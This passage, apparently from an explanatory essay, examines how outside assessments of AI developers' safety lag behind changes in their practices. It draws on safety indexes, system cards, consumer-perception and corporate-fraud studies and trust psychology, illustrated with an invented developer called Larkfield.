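# How Assessments of AI Developers' Safety Lag Behind Changes in Their Practices

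## What does it mean for a safety assessment to lag behind practice?

Assessment lag is the time between a change in an organisation's practices and the matching change in how others judge it. Patients may still avoid a hospital because of a scandal five years ago, even though it has since cleaned up its operating theatres, and passengers may still trust an airline because of careful maintenance that it has since cut. The problem is more serious for AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which can change their models and working methods within months. Customers, journalists and legislators can seldom check for themselves how carefully these companies work, so they rely on other people's earlier judgements, which were based on even older evidence.

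*Contextual Factors Surrounding Reputation Damage with Potential Implications for Reputation Repair* (Rhee and Valdez, 2009) defines a firm's reputation as the public's affective evaluation of its name, and treats that evaluation as at most loosely connected to reality. Lag is one kind of mismatch between the two. Other kinds are easily called lag too, so the terms need care.

A developer's *practice* is what it does about safety, including which tests its staff run on a new model, who can copy the model's files, and who can stop a release. A *commitment* is a published statement that the developer will do something. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how these statements change over time, counts statements of any strength from "must" to "may", so a promise that softens from "must" to "may" has changed rather than disappeared. A company can promise a test and skip it, or run a test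 for years without having promised anything. A developer's *safety record* is the dated evidence of its past practices, its failures and its responses to them. An *assessment* is any judgement of a developer's safety, whether a stranger's opinion, a newspaper story, a letter grade or an official rating.

### The documents behind the judgements

Most assessments of AI developers start from what the developers publish. The central document is the *safety framework*, a policy that sets out how a developer will judge and handle severe risks from its models. Examples are OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. According to Zhu, the developer defines capability thresholds in this document (a given level of skill at cyberattacks, for example), commits to evaluations that determine whether a model has crossed one, and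 specifies what happens if it has. In an update on safeguards, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least twelve companies that had published or announced a framework, over half of them in 2025.

A *system card* is closer to practice than a framework, which consists of commitments. It is a technical report on how a company developed, tested and deployed a particular model, roughly as defined in Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, which compares several cards for transparency. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) condenses the company's cards into summaries of each model's capabilities, safety evaluations and safeguards. Zhu left system cards out of a collection of frameworks because they report what a developer had implemented at one point in time. This makes them useful for studying lag, although developers still write the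 cards themselves.

A *safety index* compares several developers by grading them on the same list of indicators. For the July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies in six domains. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, gave them evidence on 37 indicators, drawn from public material and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators within a domain, and the institute averaged the results. The institute says it wants to create reputational pressure by making practices visible and comparable. That pressure rewards the right practices only if grades change when companies change what they do.

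The institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026, a date known as the *evidence cut-off*. It will not assess any changes a developer makes after that date, for better or worse, until the next edition.

### How the delay builds up

A developer first changes its practices. Evidence of the change then becomes available to outsiders, an assessor takes that evidence into account, and the assessor's audience revises its view. The delays between these events can be short or long, and their causes are largely unrelated to one another.

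Larkfield, an invented developer, lets its AI models write changes to the code that trains their successors. Human engineers review only a small sample of these changes. On 1 March 2025 Larkfield starts requiring human review of every change, but doesn't announce the new rule. On 30 June it releases a new model and describes the rule in the system card. The staff of a safety index stopped collecting evidence for their summer edition on 15 June, so their grade for Larkfield still reflects the earlier, limited review. They use the system card for the winter edition and publish a better grade on 20 January 2026. A bank that has restricted Larkfield as a supplier reviews its restrictions every spring. On 15 April 2026 its purchasing officer reads the new grade and lifts the restriction.

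| Date | Event | Days since the previous event | Days since the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2025 | Larkfield starts to review every change | 0 | 0 |
| 30 June 2025 | The system card describes the rule | 121 | 121 |
| 20 January 2026 | The index staff publish a better grade | 204 | 325 |
| 15 April 2026 | The bank lifts its restriction | 85 | 410 |

The total lag is 410 days, but a careful statement of lag has to name the assessment, because the index lagged by 325 days and the bank by 410. Larkfield had no occasion to publish between models, and the index staff and the bank both worked to timetables, so very little of the delay came from stubbornness. If Larkfield had released its model three weeks sooner, the summer edition could have included the news.

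Real assessments can be just as slow. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on evidence up to 31 December 2024. They were writing more than two years after the first companies signed in July 2023, so at least half a year after that cut-off. The harm from such a delay depends on the practice being assessed. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks, because developers keep adjusting their models and the software around them. They say governance and safety culture change more slowly, and think periodic deep assessments suit those areas.

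Evidence can also be public and still reach few people. Rhee and Valdez report that Toyota announced 40 recalls and Porsche 50 between 1995 and 1999, yet major American newspapers covered Toyota's recalls 249 times and Porsche's 64 times. Toyota sells far more cars, but they argue that the coverage is disproportionate even after controlling for sales. They attribute the difference partly to expectations, because a defect is more newsworthy at a firm known for reliability. A recall is a single event rather than a change in practice, so the comparison does not measure lag, but it suggests that how quickly assessors take up evidence about a firm depends on what they already believe about it.

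### Lag after a decline

The same chain delays bad news. Suppose that on 1 September 2025 Larkfield, behind schedule on a release, quietly goes back to reviewing a sample. In January 2026 it still receives the better grade, for a rule it abandoned 141 days earlier, and the bank lifts its restriction 226 days after the reason for doing so disappeared. On 10 May 2026 a former engineer tells a newspaper. Outsiders have then waited 251 days for evidence of the retreat, compared with 121 days for evidence of the improvement.

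The numbers are invented, but a difference in this direction is plausible, since a company gains by describing an improvement and mostly loses by describing a retreat. But if Rhee and Valdez are right about expectations, a developer with a good reputation for safety will attract heavier coverage once a retreat becomes public, and its audience may then revise its opinion quickly.

A developer can also improve in some areas while getting worse in others. Rhee and Valdez note that a firm can be well known for its products and have a bad environmental reputation. Google DeepMind is an example in AI, though the evidence covers its commitments and not what its staff did. The Future of Life Institute credits the company with updating its framework to cover manipulation, misalignment (a model's pursuit of goals its developer did not intend) and the use of models inside the company. In the same edition,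 it urges the company to reverse its backsliding on commitments to pause. Some opposite changes may have the same cause. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites research in which gains in privacy reduced fairness and gains in safety reduced accuracy.

An overall grade can hide changes in a company's practices. If a company rises by a full grade in one of six equally weighted domains and falls by a full grade in another, its average doesn't change. A reader who knows only about the improvement will wrongly suspect that the assessment is out of date. It makes more sense to ask about the lag for one practice at a time.

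### Judgements that only look out of date

An assessment may stay the same after a developer reforms because the assessor knows about the reform but disagrees about what safety requires, not because the assessment is out of date. For example, one of the Future of Life Institute's indicators records whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and controllable. Someone who thinks a developer can be safe without endorsing the statement will grade the same facts differently, both now and next year. Such disagreement can be substantial even between people who work together. In Wang and colleagues' study, two researchers independently scored 480 pairs of company and indicator under the same cut-off, and initially agreed on 363, or 75.6%. Stale evidence cannot easily explain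 the other 117 disagreements, which Wang and colleagues attribute mainly to the vague wording of the commitments and the uneven detail in the companies' documents.

Blaming a developer for its past conduct is different from judging its current safety. Suppose a developer carelessly exposed its users' conversations in 2024 and had repaired the fault by 2025. A user can still hold the company responsible in 2026 without being wrong about the present, because the repair doesn't change who did what in 2024. But it would be a mistake to use the old exposure as a description of current security. Graders can blur this distinction without meaning to. The Future of Life Institute's indicator for major safety incidents covers both publicly reported incidents and the company's response to them, so a low grade could express a judgement on the past, the present or both.

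Lag is hardest to distinguish from distrust of a reform that nobody has shown to be real. In the Larkfield example, the system card counted as evidence of the change. But the card contains only the company's word, and a sceptic could reasonably reply that the relevant evidence has not arrived yet. In that case, her own delay in responding to it would not have begun. The index staff would have been more trusting, as is the Future of Life Institute, which acknowledges that it cannot independently verify individual company claims and must assume that official reports are truthful. The institute calls this a significant limitation. Its entry on Meta illustrates why the sceptic's doubt is reasonable. The institute finds the quality scores of Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable, but considers them undermined by the company's active enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement.

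When evidence became available depends on what counts as evidence. Anyone who accuses a critic of lagging should therefore decide on that standard first and be able to say what the critic could have known and when.

### What a measurement requires

If a developer changed a practice on date *p* and an assessment made the matching change on date *a*, the lag is *a* − *p*. If the assessment should change but has not yet done so, the time since *p* is a lower bound on the lag. The calculation is simple, but *p* is difficult to obtain.

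Measuring the lag requires dated observations of the practice and dated assessments of it, and the observations must not come from the assessors. If a researcher infers Larkfield's conduct from its grades, she will always find a lag of zero. If she infers it from the company's announcements, she will miss the 121 days before the announcement. The assessments are fairly easy to collect. The Future of Life Institute has published four editions of its assessment since late 2024, and it carried over 35 of the 37 indicators in the July 2026 edition from the previous one. This allows comparison, but the editions are months apart, so a researcher can date a change of grade only roughly.

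Outsiders rarely observe developers' practices directly, because most of what matters happens inside the companies. Brundage and colleagues find that outsiders can see few details of how developers build, evaluate and safeguard their systems, and most third-party assessments rely on public information and public products. When a developer grants deeper access, it typically does so under a custom contract and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the result. Even when the individual findings are sound, they therefore make a poor independent record of practice over time.

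Outsiders find it especially hard to see how a company uses its models internally. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that California's SB 53 requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and that the European Union's code of practice asks for a description of how a model has been used. Neither specifies what information about internal deployments developers should disclose or make public. Among the disclosures Charnock and colleagues propose is the proportion of changes to the training pipeline that a human expert reviews, which is the figure that Larkfield changed. If outsiders received that figure every quarter and could check it, they could tell when Larkfield improved and when it retreated. At present, they get something closer to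 an occasional glimpse. For example, a staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities. An exercise like this covers only one point in time, so it would have to be repeated to show change.

Published commitments do not fill the gap. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve frameworks against 65 criteria and found commitments so vague that it is hard to tell whether a company has kept them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes outside checks on compliance as limited, partly because most frameworks are recent and there are no standardised external audits. According to Stanford HAI, there are no standardised data for tracking progress on fairness, privacy and explainability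 over time.

Researchers tend to use disclosure as a stand-in for practice, but a company can change one without changing the other. Wang and colleagues gave a company a zero on an indicator when they couldn't find sufficient public documentation, so a company that acts but publishes nothing gets the same score as one that does nothing. The companies that signed the White House commitments in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and those that signed that September averaged 44.6%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier group had more time to publish documentation, but since both groups had over 15 months, they think it more likely that the earlier group's business practices fit the commitments better. They may well be right, but scores based only on public documents can't show which explanation is correct.

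## How long do assessments take to catch up after an organisation changes?

Assessment lag is easier to measure for consumer products than for AI developers, because product tests and opinion polls both go back many years. Mitra and Golder (2006), in *How Does Objective Quality Affect Perceived Quality?*, matched the two for 241 products in 46 categories over 12 years. On average, customers' opinions took about six years to fully reflect a change in quality, with only about 20% of the total effect appearing in the first year. Other studies of how long reputations take to recover have found times from a few weeks to more than three years, mostly because they measure between different events.

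### Product quality and what buyers think of it

For objective quality, Mitra and Golder used ratings from Consumer Reports, an American magazine that tests products. The ratings combine instrument readings with expert scores on attributes where all buyers agree on what is better, such as a computer's processing speed and reliability. They leave out looks and brand image. For perceived quality, Mitra and Golder used Equitrends, a survey in which Total Research Corporation asked more than 30,000 people a year to rate products from zero to ten. People could rate products they had never used. The data covered six to 12 years for each product, with 1,926 observations in total.

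Mitra and Golder found that perceived quality made 19% of its eventual change in the year that quality itself changed, and 35% by the end of the following year. They estimated that the whole process took between five and eight years. They also mention Google. The public took three years after its launch to recognise it as the superior search engine, although anyone could have compared it with a rival in a minute.

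Opinion responded faster to declines in quality than to improvements. Mitra and Golder compared 54 products whose quality had risen with 49 whose quality had fallen, and found that a fall had the larger effect on opinion over the first two years. They did not find the significant effect they had predicted for later years, so the evidence does not show that the response to declines lasts longer.

Customers were three years quicker to recognise improvements by high-reputation brands than by other brands, and one year slower to punish declines. Over the first two years, a fall in quality at a high-reputation brand had no significant effect on opinion. This seems to conflict with the heavy newspaper coverage of Toyota's recalls, which suggested that the public would quickly notice a lapse by a well-regarded firm. The likely explanation is that reporters cover recalls but not products that do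 slightly worse in laboratory tests. A gradual decline in an AI developer's safety work would be more like the slightly worse product than the recall.

I would not put much weight on the exact size of this advantage, because Mitra and Golder used BusinessWeek rankings for 2000 and 2001 to identify the high-reputation brands, while their quality data cover 1989 to 2000.

A brand whose improvements customers noticed quickly during the 1990s was more likely to appear in those rankings, so part of the advantage may have caused the reputation rather than resulted from it.

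Some of the six-year delay may also come from people rating older products, rather than from slow judgement. Someone who rates a make of washing machine in 1996 may be accurately describing a machine from 1990, while the magazine's testers examine what is on sale now. This matters less for AI, since a developer can replace the model behind its service overnight.

*Perception Versus Reality* (Akdeniz, 2009) quotes a General Motors spokesman who complained in 2004 of a "perception lag" between the quality of the company's vehicles and customers' view of it. A company with a poor reputation has reason to say this whether or not it is true. Ford had better grounds for the complaint, because in J.D. Power's 2008 study of new-car quality the Ford brand had only two more problems per 100 cars than Honda, and Ford's Mercury brand had fewer than Honda.

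### The partial-adjustment formula

A simple way to model this kind of catching up is the partial-adjustment formula:

A(t) = A(t−1) + k[P(t) − A(t−1)]

Here P(t) is practice in year t, A(t) is the assessment of it, and k is the share of the gap between them that the assessor closes each year. Suppose a company's practice rises from 0 to 100 and stays there, and k is 0.2. In the first year the assessment moves a fifth of the way, to 20. The remaining gap is 80, so in the second year the assessment gains 16 points and reaches 36. After n years the assessment reflects 1 − (1 − k)ⁿ of the change. After six years that is 1 − 0.8⁶, or 74%, and it doesn't pass 90% until the eleventh year.

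A rule of this form, which economists call adaptive expectations, has some experimental support. In *The Effects of Advertised and Observed Quality*, Kopalle and Lehmann found in two computer-controlled shopping experiments that the rule described how shoppers revised their expectations once they had observed a new product's quality.

Against Mitra and Golder's estimates, the formula does well at first and then falls behind:

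| Years, counting the year of the change | Formula with k = 0.2 | Mitra and Golder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 19% |
| 2 | 36% | 35% |
| 6 | 74% | all, or nearly all |

To finish in six years, opinion has to cover the last 65 points in four years, or about 16 a year, the same pace as in the second year. Under the formula, the yearly movement keeps shrinking and is less than 7 points by the sixth year. A larger k doesn't solve the problem. With k at 0.32, about 90% of the change registers within six years, but 32% registers in the first year, far more than Mitra and Golder found. The mismatch may be smaller than it looks, because they define the duration as the time to reach a preset percentage of the long-term effect, and the lower that percentage is, the closer the two curves are.

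Mitra and Golder's model has no single rate of adjustment. They estimate the effect of a change in quality in the same year, by the end of the next year and cumulatively over an unlimited period, and they test whether these effects differ between rises and falls in quality and between brands. The formula instead applies the same k to good and bad news and to every company. It also assumes that the assessment eventually matches practice. In Mitra and Golder's estimates, the same-year effect was about 10% of the change in objective quality and 19% of the long-term effect, which implies that perceived quality eventually moved only about half as much as objective quality. The two measures use different scales, so this doesn't prove a permanent misjudgement, but Mitra and Golder did not observe perceived quality catching up completely.

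The formula is still useful for organisations that keep changing. If practice improves by the same amount every year, the assessment eventually lags practice by (1 − k)/k years of improvement, or four years when k is 0.2. If public opinion of AI developers behaved like this, people in late 2026 would in effect be judging them by their practices in late 2022, before the first companies signed the White House commitments.

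When an improvement is temporary, the assessment is too low while the improvement lasts and too high after it ends. Suppose the company keeps up its better practice for two years and then drops it. The assessment rises only to 36 while practice is at 100, and it is still at 23 two years after practice returns to 0.

### Credibility after fraud

An outsider can test a computer but usually can't test a company's accounts, so firms that have committed accounting fraud are in some ways a closer parallel to AI developers. *Restoring trust after fraud* (Farber, 2005) compared a control sample with 87 firms that the US Securities and Exchange Commission had identified as fraudulently manipulating their financial statements. In the year before detection, the fraud firms had fewer outside directors, and their audit committees met less often and included fewer financial experts. Their chief executives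 were more likely to chair the board.

Three years after detection, the fraud firms were similar to the control firms in the number and percentage of outside directors, and their audit committees met more often. But neither the number of analysts following the fraud firms nor institutional investors' shareholdings in them had increased.

That looks like a lag of at least three years, but Farber also found that the firms that improved their governance had better share-price performance, even after he allowed for their earnings, so some investors evidently did respond. The analysts may have stayed away for reasons unrelated to trust, for instance because a firm had shrunk. They may also have cared more about the accounts than the board. Adding outside directors doesn't by itself make accounts honest, so an analyst who wanted to see several years of clean figures first was not necessarily relying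 on an outdated view of the firm.

*Governance and Performance Changes after Accusations of Corporate Fraud* (Marciukaityte, Szewczyk and colleagues, 2006) used a broader sample, and its results are more encouraging for reformers. It looked at American companies accused of fraud or regulatory violations between 1978 and 2001. These companies also brought more outside directors onto their boards and monitoring committees, and their long-run share-price and operating performance was comparable to that of matched companies that had not been accused. This is evidence against a lasting penalty, but not quite evidence of a full recovery, because a share price can fall sharply on the day of an accusation and then perform normally from the lower level.

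The strength of investors' reactions to a company's earnings reports is a more direct measure of whether they believe the company. CPA Practice Advisor (2014) describes research on companies that had restated their earnings to correct accounting irregularities rather than honest errors. Investors reacted less strongly to these companies' earnings reports for 11 quarters, or nearly three years, after the restatement. The parallel in AI would be readers giving less weight to a developer's next several system cards after it had published a misleading one. However, the 11 quarters measure how long the distrust lasted, and some of that distrust may have been deserved.

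Distrust can also extend to conduct unrelated to the original offence. In *When a Sinner Does a Good Deed*, Shu and Wong (2018) studied Chinese listed companies that donated to relief funds after the 2008 Sichuan earthquake, comparing donors previously sanctioned for securities fraud with donors that had no such sanctions. They used an event study, which measures how far a share price departs from its expected course around an announcement. Shareholders judged the sanctioned companies' donations less favourably, especially where the fraud had been more serious or the company had taken fewer remedial actions since.

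Shu and Wong treat this as evidence that an old reputation affects how shareholders interpret new actions. Their result concerns the size of the penalty, so it doesn't show how long the penalty lasts. The finding on remedial actions also suggests that shareholders paid some attention to what companies had done since the fraud.

Share prices are an awkward measure of trust in this case. In *Getting Back a Level Playing Field under State Capitalism*, Du, Lu and colleagues (2019) found that the market reacted strongly and positively when companies outside state control donated to relief for the same earthquake. They argue that giving to causes the government favours helps such companies win the government's trust and escape discrimination. Shareholders in a fraud-tainted company, whatever their own view of its character, may have expected officials to be harder to win over.

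### Recoveries that took weeks or months

The best evidence of fast recovery comes from Germany. *Econometric Essays on Protecting, Growing, and Benefiting from Customer-Based Brand Equity* (Backhaus, 2017) includes a study, conducted with Marc Fischer, of 214 crises at 69 brands, ranging from faulty products to environmental scandals. Backhaus and Fischer tracked weekly consumer ratings from the pollster YouGov for five years, using up to 25 competing brands for comparison. In the week the news broke, a brand's rating fell by about two points more than its industry's average, on a scale from −100 to +100. The drop was 5.7 points for environmental scandals and 1.3 points for faulty products. None of the crises caused a permanent loss. Ratings recovered in 2.6 months on average, and the slowest recovery took a little over nine months.

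Their statistical model has an adjustment rate that plays much the same part as k, and for brand ratings it was about 0.4 a week. A k of 0.2 a year is roughly 0.004 a week, so on this measure German consumers closed the gap almost a hundred times as fast as the consumers in Mitra and Golder's study.

However, Backhaus and Fischer measured how long bad news depressed a rating and did not track whether the company had fixed anything, so their study doesn't show how long ratings take to catch up with a change in practice. A brand that had changed nothing could also recover within months, once people stopped thinking about the story. Its rating would then have improved before its practice did, which is also a failure to track practice. If an AI developer's ratings rebound soon after an incident, that does not show that the public has noticed its repairs.

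The effects of bad news sometimes last longer. Hansen, Kupfer and Hennig-Thurau (2018), in *Brand crises in the digital age*, combined daily YouGov data with a survey of 997 consumers to study 78 social-media firestorms, sudden waves of angry posts about a brand. They found a short-term fall in brand perceptions in 58% of cases and negative long-term effects in 40%.

Slower recoveries also occur among prominent companies. The University of Kansas' *Corporations with strong reputations don't recover as quickly from PR crises* describes a 2018 study in which Matt Tidwell compared a handful of well-regarded corporations' scores in two established reputation rankings before and after a crisis. The companies included Volkswagen after its diesel-emissions scandal and Target after a data breach. About half had not regained their earlier level by the time of the study, and the others took about two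 years on average. Volkswagen's scandal and a Starbucks controversy that Tidwell also studied both date from 2015, so those companies had had little more than three years at most to recover when he presented his results in March 2018. The two-year average is only a rough indication, because the companies were few and were chosen because their crises were famous.

The times are easier to compare alongside the events that started the clock:

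| Study | Start of the clock | Did the researchers observe practice? | Whose assessment | Time to recover or adjust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitra and Golder | A change in tested quality | Yes | Consumers | About six years |
| Farber | Detection of fraud | In part, through boards and audit committees | Analysts and institutional investors | No increase after three years |
| CPA Practice Advisor | A material restatement | No | Investors | 11 quarters |
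| University of Kansas | A public crisis | No | Consumers | About two years, or no recovery yet |
| Backhaus | The first news report | No | Consumers | 2.6 months on average |

Only Mitra and Golder start from a measured change in practice and follow the assessment until it has caught up. Farber comes close, but he counts from when the fraud came to light. The reforms came later, so the lag behind them was less than three years when he looked. The other studies measure how long a penalty lasts. A two-year penalty could be too long for a company that reformed within a month, or far too short for one that never reformed.

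### Rare failures and hidden safeguards

The consumers Mitra and Golder studied could learn about products from a magazine's repeated tests and from their own use, but people judging AI safety mostly lack such help. Kopalle and Lehmann found that shoppers changed their expectations more in response to quality they observed than to quality sellers advertised, and that they discounted good news while accepting bad news more readily. Much of the evidence that a developer has improved its safeguards is closer to advertising, since it comes from the developer's own documents. This suggests that public opinion of a developer's safety would catch up with an improvement more slowly than opinion of a computer or a car.

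Assessments catch up even more slowly when failures are rare. Suppose that Larkfield, the invented developer, has had a serious public failure once every four years on average, and that a reform halves the rate. An outsider who can see only the failures starts out giving even odds that the reform worked. If failures occur at random, the chance of three years without one is 47% if nothing has changed and 69% if the reform worked. After three years without a failure, she should therefore put the probability that it worked at only 59%. She would need almost 24 such years to reach 95%. Even an unprejudiced outsider would be this slow, because the failures alone provide very little information.

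The same arithmetic suggests that declines in safety may not register faster than improvements, even though declines in product quality did. A buyer notices when a new computer keeps crashing. But if Larkfield quietly abandons its reform, outsiders may see nothing unusual for years, and each year without a failure will count slightly in the company's favour. When a failure does come, opinion may change within days. Assessments would then show a long period of unjustified confidence followed by a sudden correction, rather than the smooth curve of the partial-adjustment formula.

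On the other hand, people who grade AI developers may update faster than the consumers Mitra and Golder surveyed. Most of those consumers had no particular reason to keep up with test results, while the graders are paid or have volunteered to study the evidence. A grader who sets aside the previous grade and judges only the new evidence has a k of 1 in the formula at each edition. Her lag consists only of the wait for evidence and for the next edition, unless the rating's rules require her to count old failures. Applying the six-year figure to a safety index would therefore be a mistake, even if it turned out to be about right for the index's readers.

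However, graders may not start afresh that completely. According to *The Quality Double Whammy*, a study of how people judge service quality, prior beliefs affect both people's overall opinions and how they perceive new evidence. The partial-adjustment formula counts an old opinion only once, as the starting point. If a grader who remembers a developer's poor record also reads its latest system card less generously, the old opinion counts twice, and her assessment will move less than the new evidence warrants.

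## Why do people keep judging an organisation by its past failures?

A grader's view of what caused an old failure largely determines how much it affects her reading of new evidence. If she blames a lack of skill or care, she sees it as a *competence failure*, which good work afterwards can make up for fairly quickly. An *integrity failure*, which she puts down to bad faith or bad values, does more lasting harm because it also gives people a reason to doubt whatever the organisation tells them next.

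### What a single lie or a single success reveals

Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, explain the difference with an older theory of how people infer character from behaviour. Most people assume that a skilled person may perform well or badly, depending on effort and circumstances, while an unskilled person can only perform badly. They therefore treat one success as strong evidence of skill and one failure as weak evidence against it. But they assume that a dishonest person will often behave honestly, for instance when somebody is watching, while an honest person never cheats. They therefore treat one honest act as weak evidence of honesty and one dishonest act as nearly conclusive evidence of dishonesty. Kim and colleagues point out that people still see someone who embezzled once as an embezzler, even after years without another theft.

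Some invented numbers show how much harder it can be to recover from a deception than from a failed task. Suppose a skilled engineer succeeds at a hard task 80% of the time and an unskilled one 10% of the time. A success is eight times as likely from the skilled engineer, while a failure is only four and a half times as likely from the unskilled one, so one success more than cancels one failure. Now suppose an honest manager misleads outsiders 1% of the time and a dishonest one 30% of the time. A deception is 30 times as likely from the dishonest manager, but a truthful statement is only about 1.4 times as likely from the honest one, so it takes ten truthful statements to cancel one deception. If an observer believes that honest managers never mislead anybody, one deception will convince her that a manager is dishonest, and no number of truthful statements will change her mind.

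### The same tax return, explained in two ways

Kim and colleagues tested these ideas on 200 business students, who played a manager hiring a senior tax accountant. The students watched a job interview in which the recruiter raised an accusation from the candidate's previous employer that she had filed a tax return understating a client's capital gains. Some students heard that she hadn't known the tax rules well enough, and others that she had done it on purpose. Both accusations were hearsay. The candidate then either apologised and promised it wouldn't happen again, or denied everything and blamed office politics.

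In a pilot study, 71 other students rated the candidate just before and just after the accusation, on a scale from 1 to 7. Being accused of ignorance cut her competence rating from 5.64 to 2.68, and being accused of deliberate cheating cut her integrity rating from 5.11 to 2.14. The two falls were almost the same size, but an apology reversed much more of the first than the second. In the main experiment, the candidate who apologised for her ignorance scored 4.56 for competence, regaining nearly two thirds of the loss. The candidate who apologised for cheating scored 2.73 for integrity, regaining only a fifth. These estimates of recovery are rough because the pilot and the main experiment used different students. The candidate who denied cheating scored 4.39 for integrity, far higher than the one who apologised for it.

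The experiment supports the theory better for honesty than for skill. After the accusation of ignorance, the candidate's competence rating was almost no higher when she apologised than when she denied the accusation, which earned her 4.46. The apology mainly made her look more honest. The students also never saw her do any more work, so the experiment didn't test whether a later success would have restored their faith in her ability.

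The faulty return was the same throughout, and only the explanation varied. Kim and colleagues conclude that many breaches of trust are ambiguous enough to support either explanation. The first people to explain a failure therefore have a good deal of influence over how long it counts against an organisation.

### When an accusation turns out to be false

Psychologists use the term *continued influence* for information that still affects people's judgement after they have learned that it is false. Kim and colleagues' second experiment comes close to testing this. After the interview, 444 students read that the state accountancy board, following an independent audit, had either found the candidate guilty or cleared her. The table compares their average ratings of her integrity with those from the first experiment, in which nobody had ruled on the matter.

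| Accusation | Her response | No ruling | Board finds her guilty | Board clears her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance of the rules | Apology | 5.32 | 4.60 | 5.34 |
| Ignorance of the rules | Denial | 4.27 | 2.62 | 5.07 |
| Deliberate cheating | Apology | 2.73 | 2.63 | 3.39 |
| Deliberate cheating | Denial | 4.39 | 2.72 | 5.30 |

The candidate who denied cheating and then won her case scored 5.30, slightly above the 5.11 that the pilot group gave before hearing any accusation, so the correction seems to have worked completely in that case. When the candidate had apologised for cheating, the same ruling raised her score only to 3.39.

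Kim and colleagues attribute the low score to suspicion, since the ruling implied that her apology had been untrue. That makes the result an imperfect example of continued influence, because a false confession is a real reason to be suspicious of someone. The students might also have believed her confession over the audit. About a quarter of them got at least one of four factual questions about the case wrong, so a few may not have taken in the ruling.

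Even with those doubts, the result suggests that an organisation takes a risk when it apologises before it knows what happened. If an AI developer rushes to admit that it misled the public, and an investigation later finds that it made an honest mistake, people may still judge it by the admission.

By contrast, a guilty candidate who falsely denied cheating scored no worse for integrity than one who admitted it, although students were much less willing to hire the one who lied (2.82 against 4.07). Kim and colleagues worry that penalising liars so little encourages false denials.

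### How an old judgement shapes new evidence

Mishina, Block and Mannor (2012), in *The path dependence of organizational reputation*, argue that people judge organisations in a similar way to job applicants, even though a company's staff may have changed since it last did something wrong. Their paper is theoretical, and Notre Dame's *Bad Rap Against Your Reputation?* describes it as drawing on existing psychological research. Mishina and colleagues separate a company's reputation for capability, which concerns the quality of its work, from its reputation for character. Shu and Wong quote their definition of character reputation as a collective judgement of a firm's "incentives and behavioural tendencies". By this definition, judging a company's character partly means predicting what it will do when it has something to gain.

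Judgement is *path-dependent* when earlier events affect how people interpret later ones. Two companies with identical practices today can then receive different assessments because one of them once lied.

Suppose that Larkfield left a worrying test result out of a system card, and a customer decides it did so on purpose. She will soon forget most of the details but remember Larkfield as a developer that hides things. *Reputations in Flux* (Bundy, 2014) quotes Mishina and colleagues, who call reputation a "cognitive shorthand" that people use when more specific information is unavailable or too hard to get. Outsiders are usually in that position with AI developers.

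Larkfield's next system card reports no worrying results. Another customer, who trusts Larkfield, concludes that the model is probably safe, while the distrustful customer concludes that Larkfield has hidden something again. If she then remembers this card as a second case of concealment, her distrust grows without any new evidence against the company, because she is treating a conclusion that came from her distrust as a reason for it.

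The shareholders in Shu and Wong's study, who thought less of earthquake donations from companies with a record of fraud, may have reasoned in this way. *Shame on who?* (Nardella, Brammer and Surdu, 2020) found a similar pattern in responses to accusations of corporate misconduct. Companies with the worst records of social responsibility were more likely to lose reputation over accusations that no court had confirmed, while companies with the best records lost reputation when a court confirmed their fault. People who already thought badly of a company seem to have needed only an unproven accusation to think worse of it.

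The result for companies with poor records was unexpected, because Nardella and colleagues had reasoned that misconduct by such companies would surprise nobody and so change few opinions. They also found that most reputations stayed fairly stable after misconduct, whatever the company's record. Path dependence can therefore protect a company that has started to behave badly, as well as hold back one that has reformed.

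### Why trust is easier to lose than to gain

In Mitra and Golder's study, opinion of consumer products fell faster than it rose. Slovic (1993), in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, argued that trust in those who manage dangerous technologies also falls more easily than it rises. He gave 103 college students 45 imaginary news items about the management of a large nuclear power plant in their community. The students said whether each item would raise or lower their trust and rated how strongly, from 1 to 7. Bad news had much stronger effects than good news. Half the students gave the top rating to a report that the plant's neighbours were in worse health than average, but only about 18% gave it to a report that the neighbours were in better health.

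Slovic suggests several reasons. Bad news usually concerns a definite event, such as an accident or a lie, while good news often means only that nothing went wrong. People also find sources of bad news more believable than sources of good news. Once they distrust an organisation, they tend to avoid contact that might change their minds.

However, some of Slovic's good news was weaker evidence than the bad news. A badly run plant could make its neighbours ill, but a well-run plant wouldn't make them healthier than average, so their good health is little evidence of good management. A year without an accident is also weak evidence where accidents are rare, just as Larkfield's three years without a serious failure were weak evidence for the outsider. A fair-minded student could therefore have given lopsided answers to many of Slovic's questions.

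One item of good news did have a strong effect, the creation of an advisory board of local citizens and environmentalists with legal authority to shut the plant down. About 38% of the students gave it the top rating. Most of the other reassuring items left the plant's managers in control, but the board would have protected the neighbours even if the managers were dishonest.

*New Information and Social Trust* (2002) describes two surveys that tested Slovic's principle on the nuclear power industry and the food supply. The results depended on people's initial trust in the industry as well as on whether the news was good or bad. A piece of bad news about an AI developer is therefore unlikely to change everyone's opinion of it by the same amount.

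### Why an apology can hurt a company

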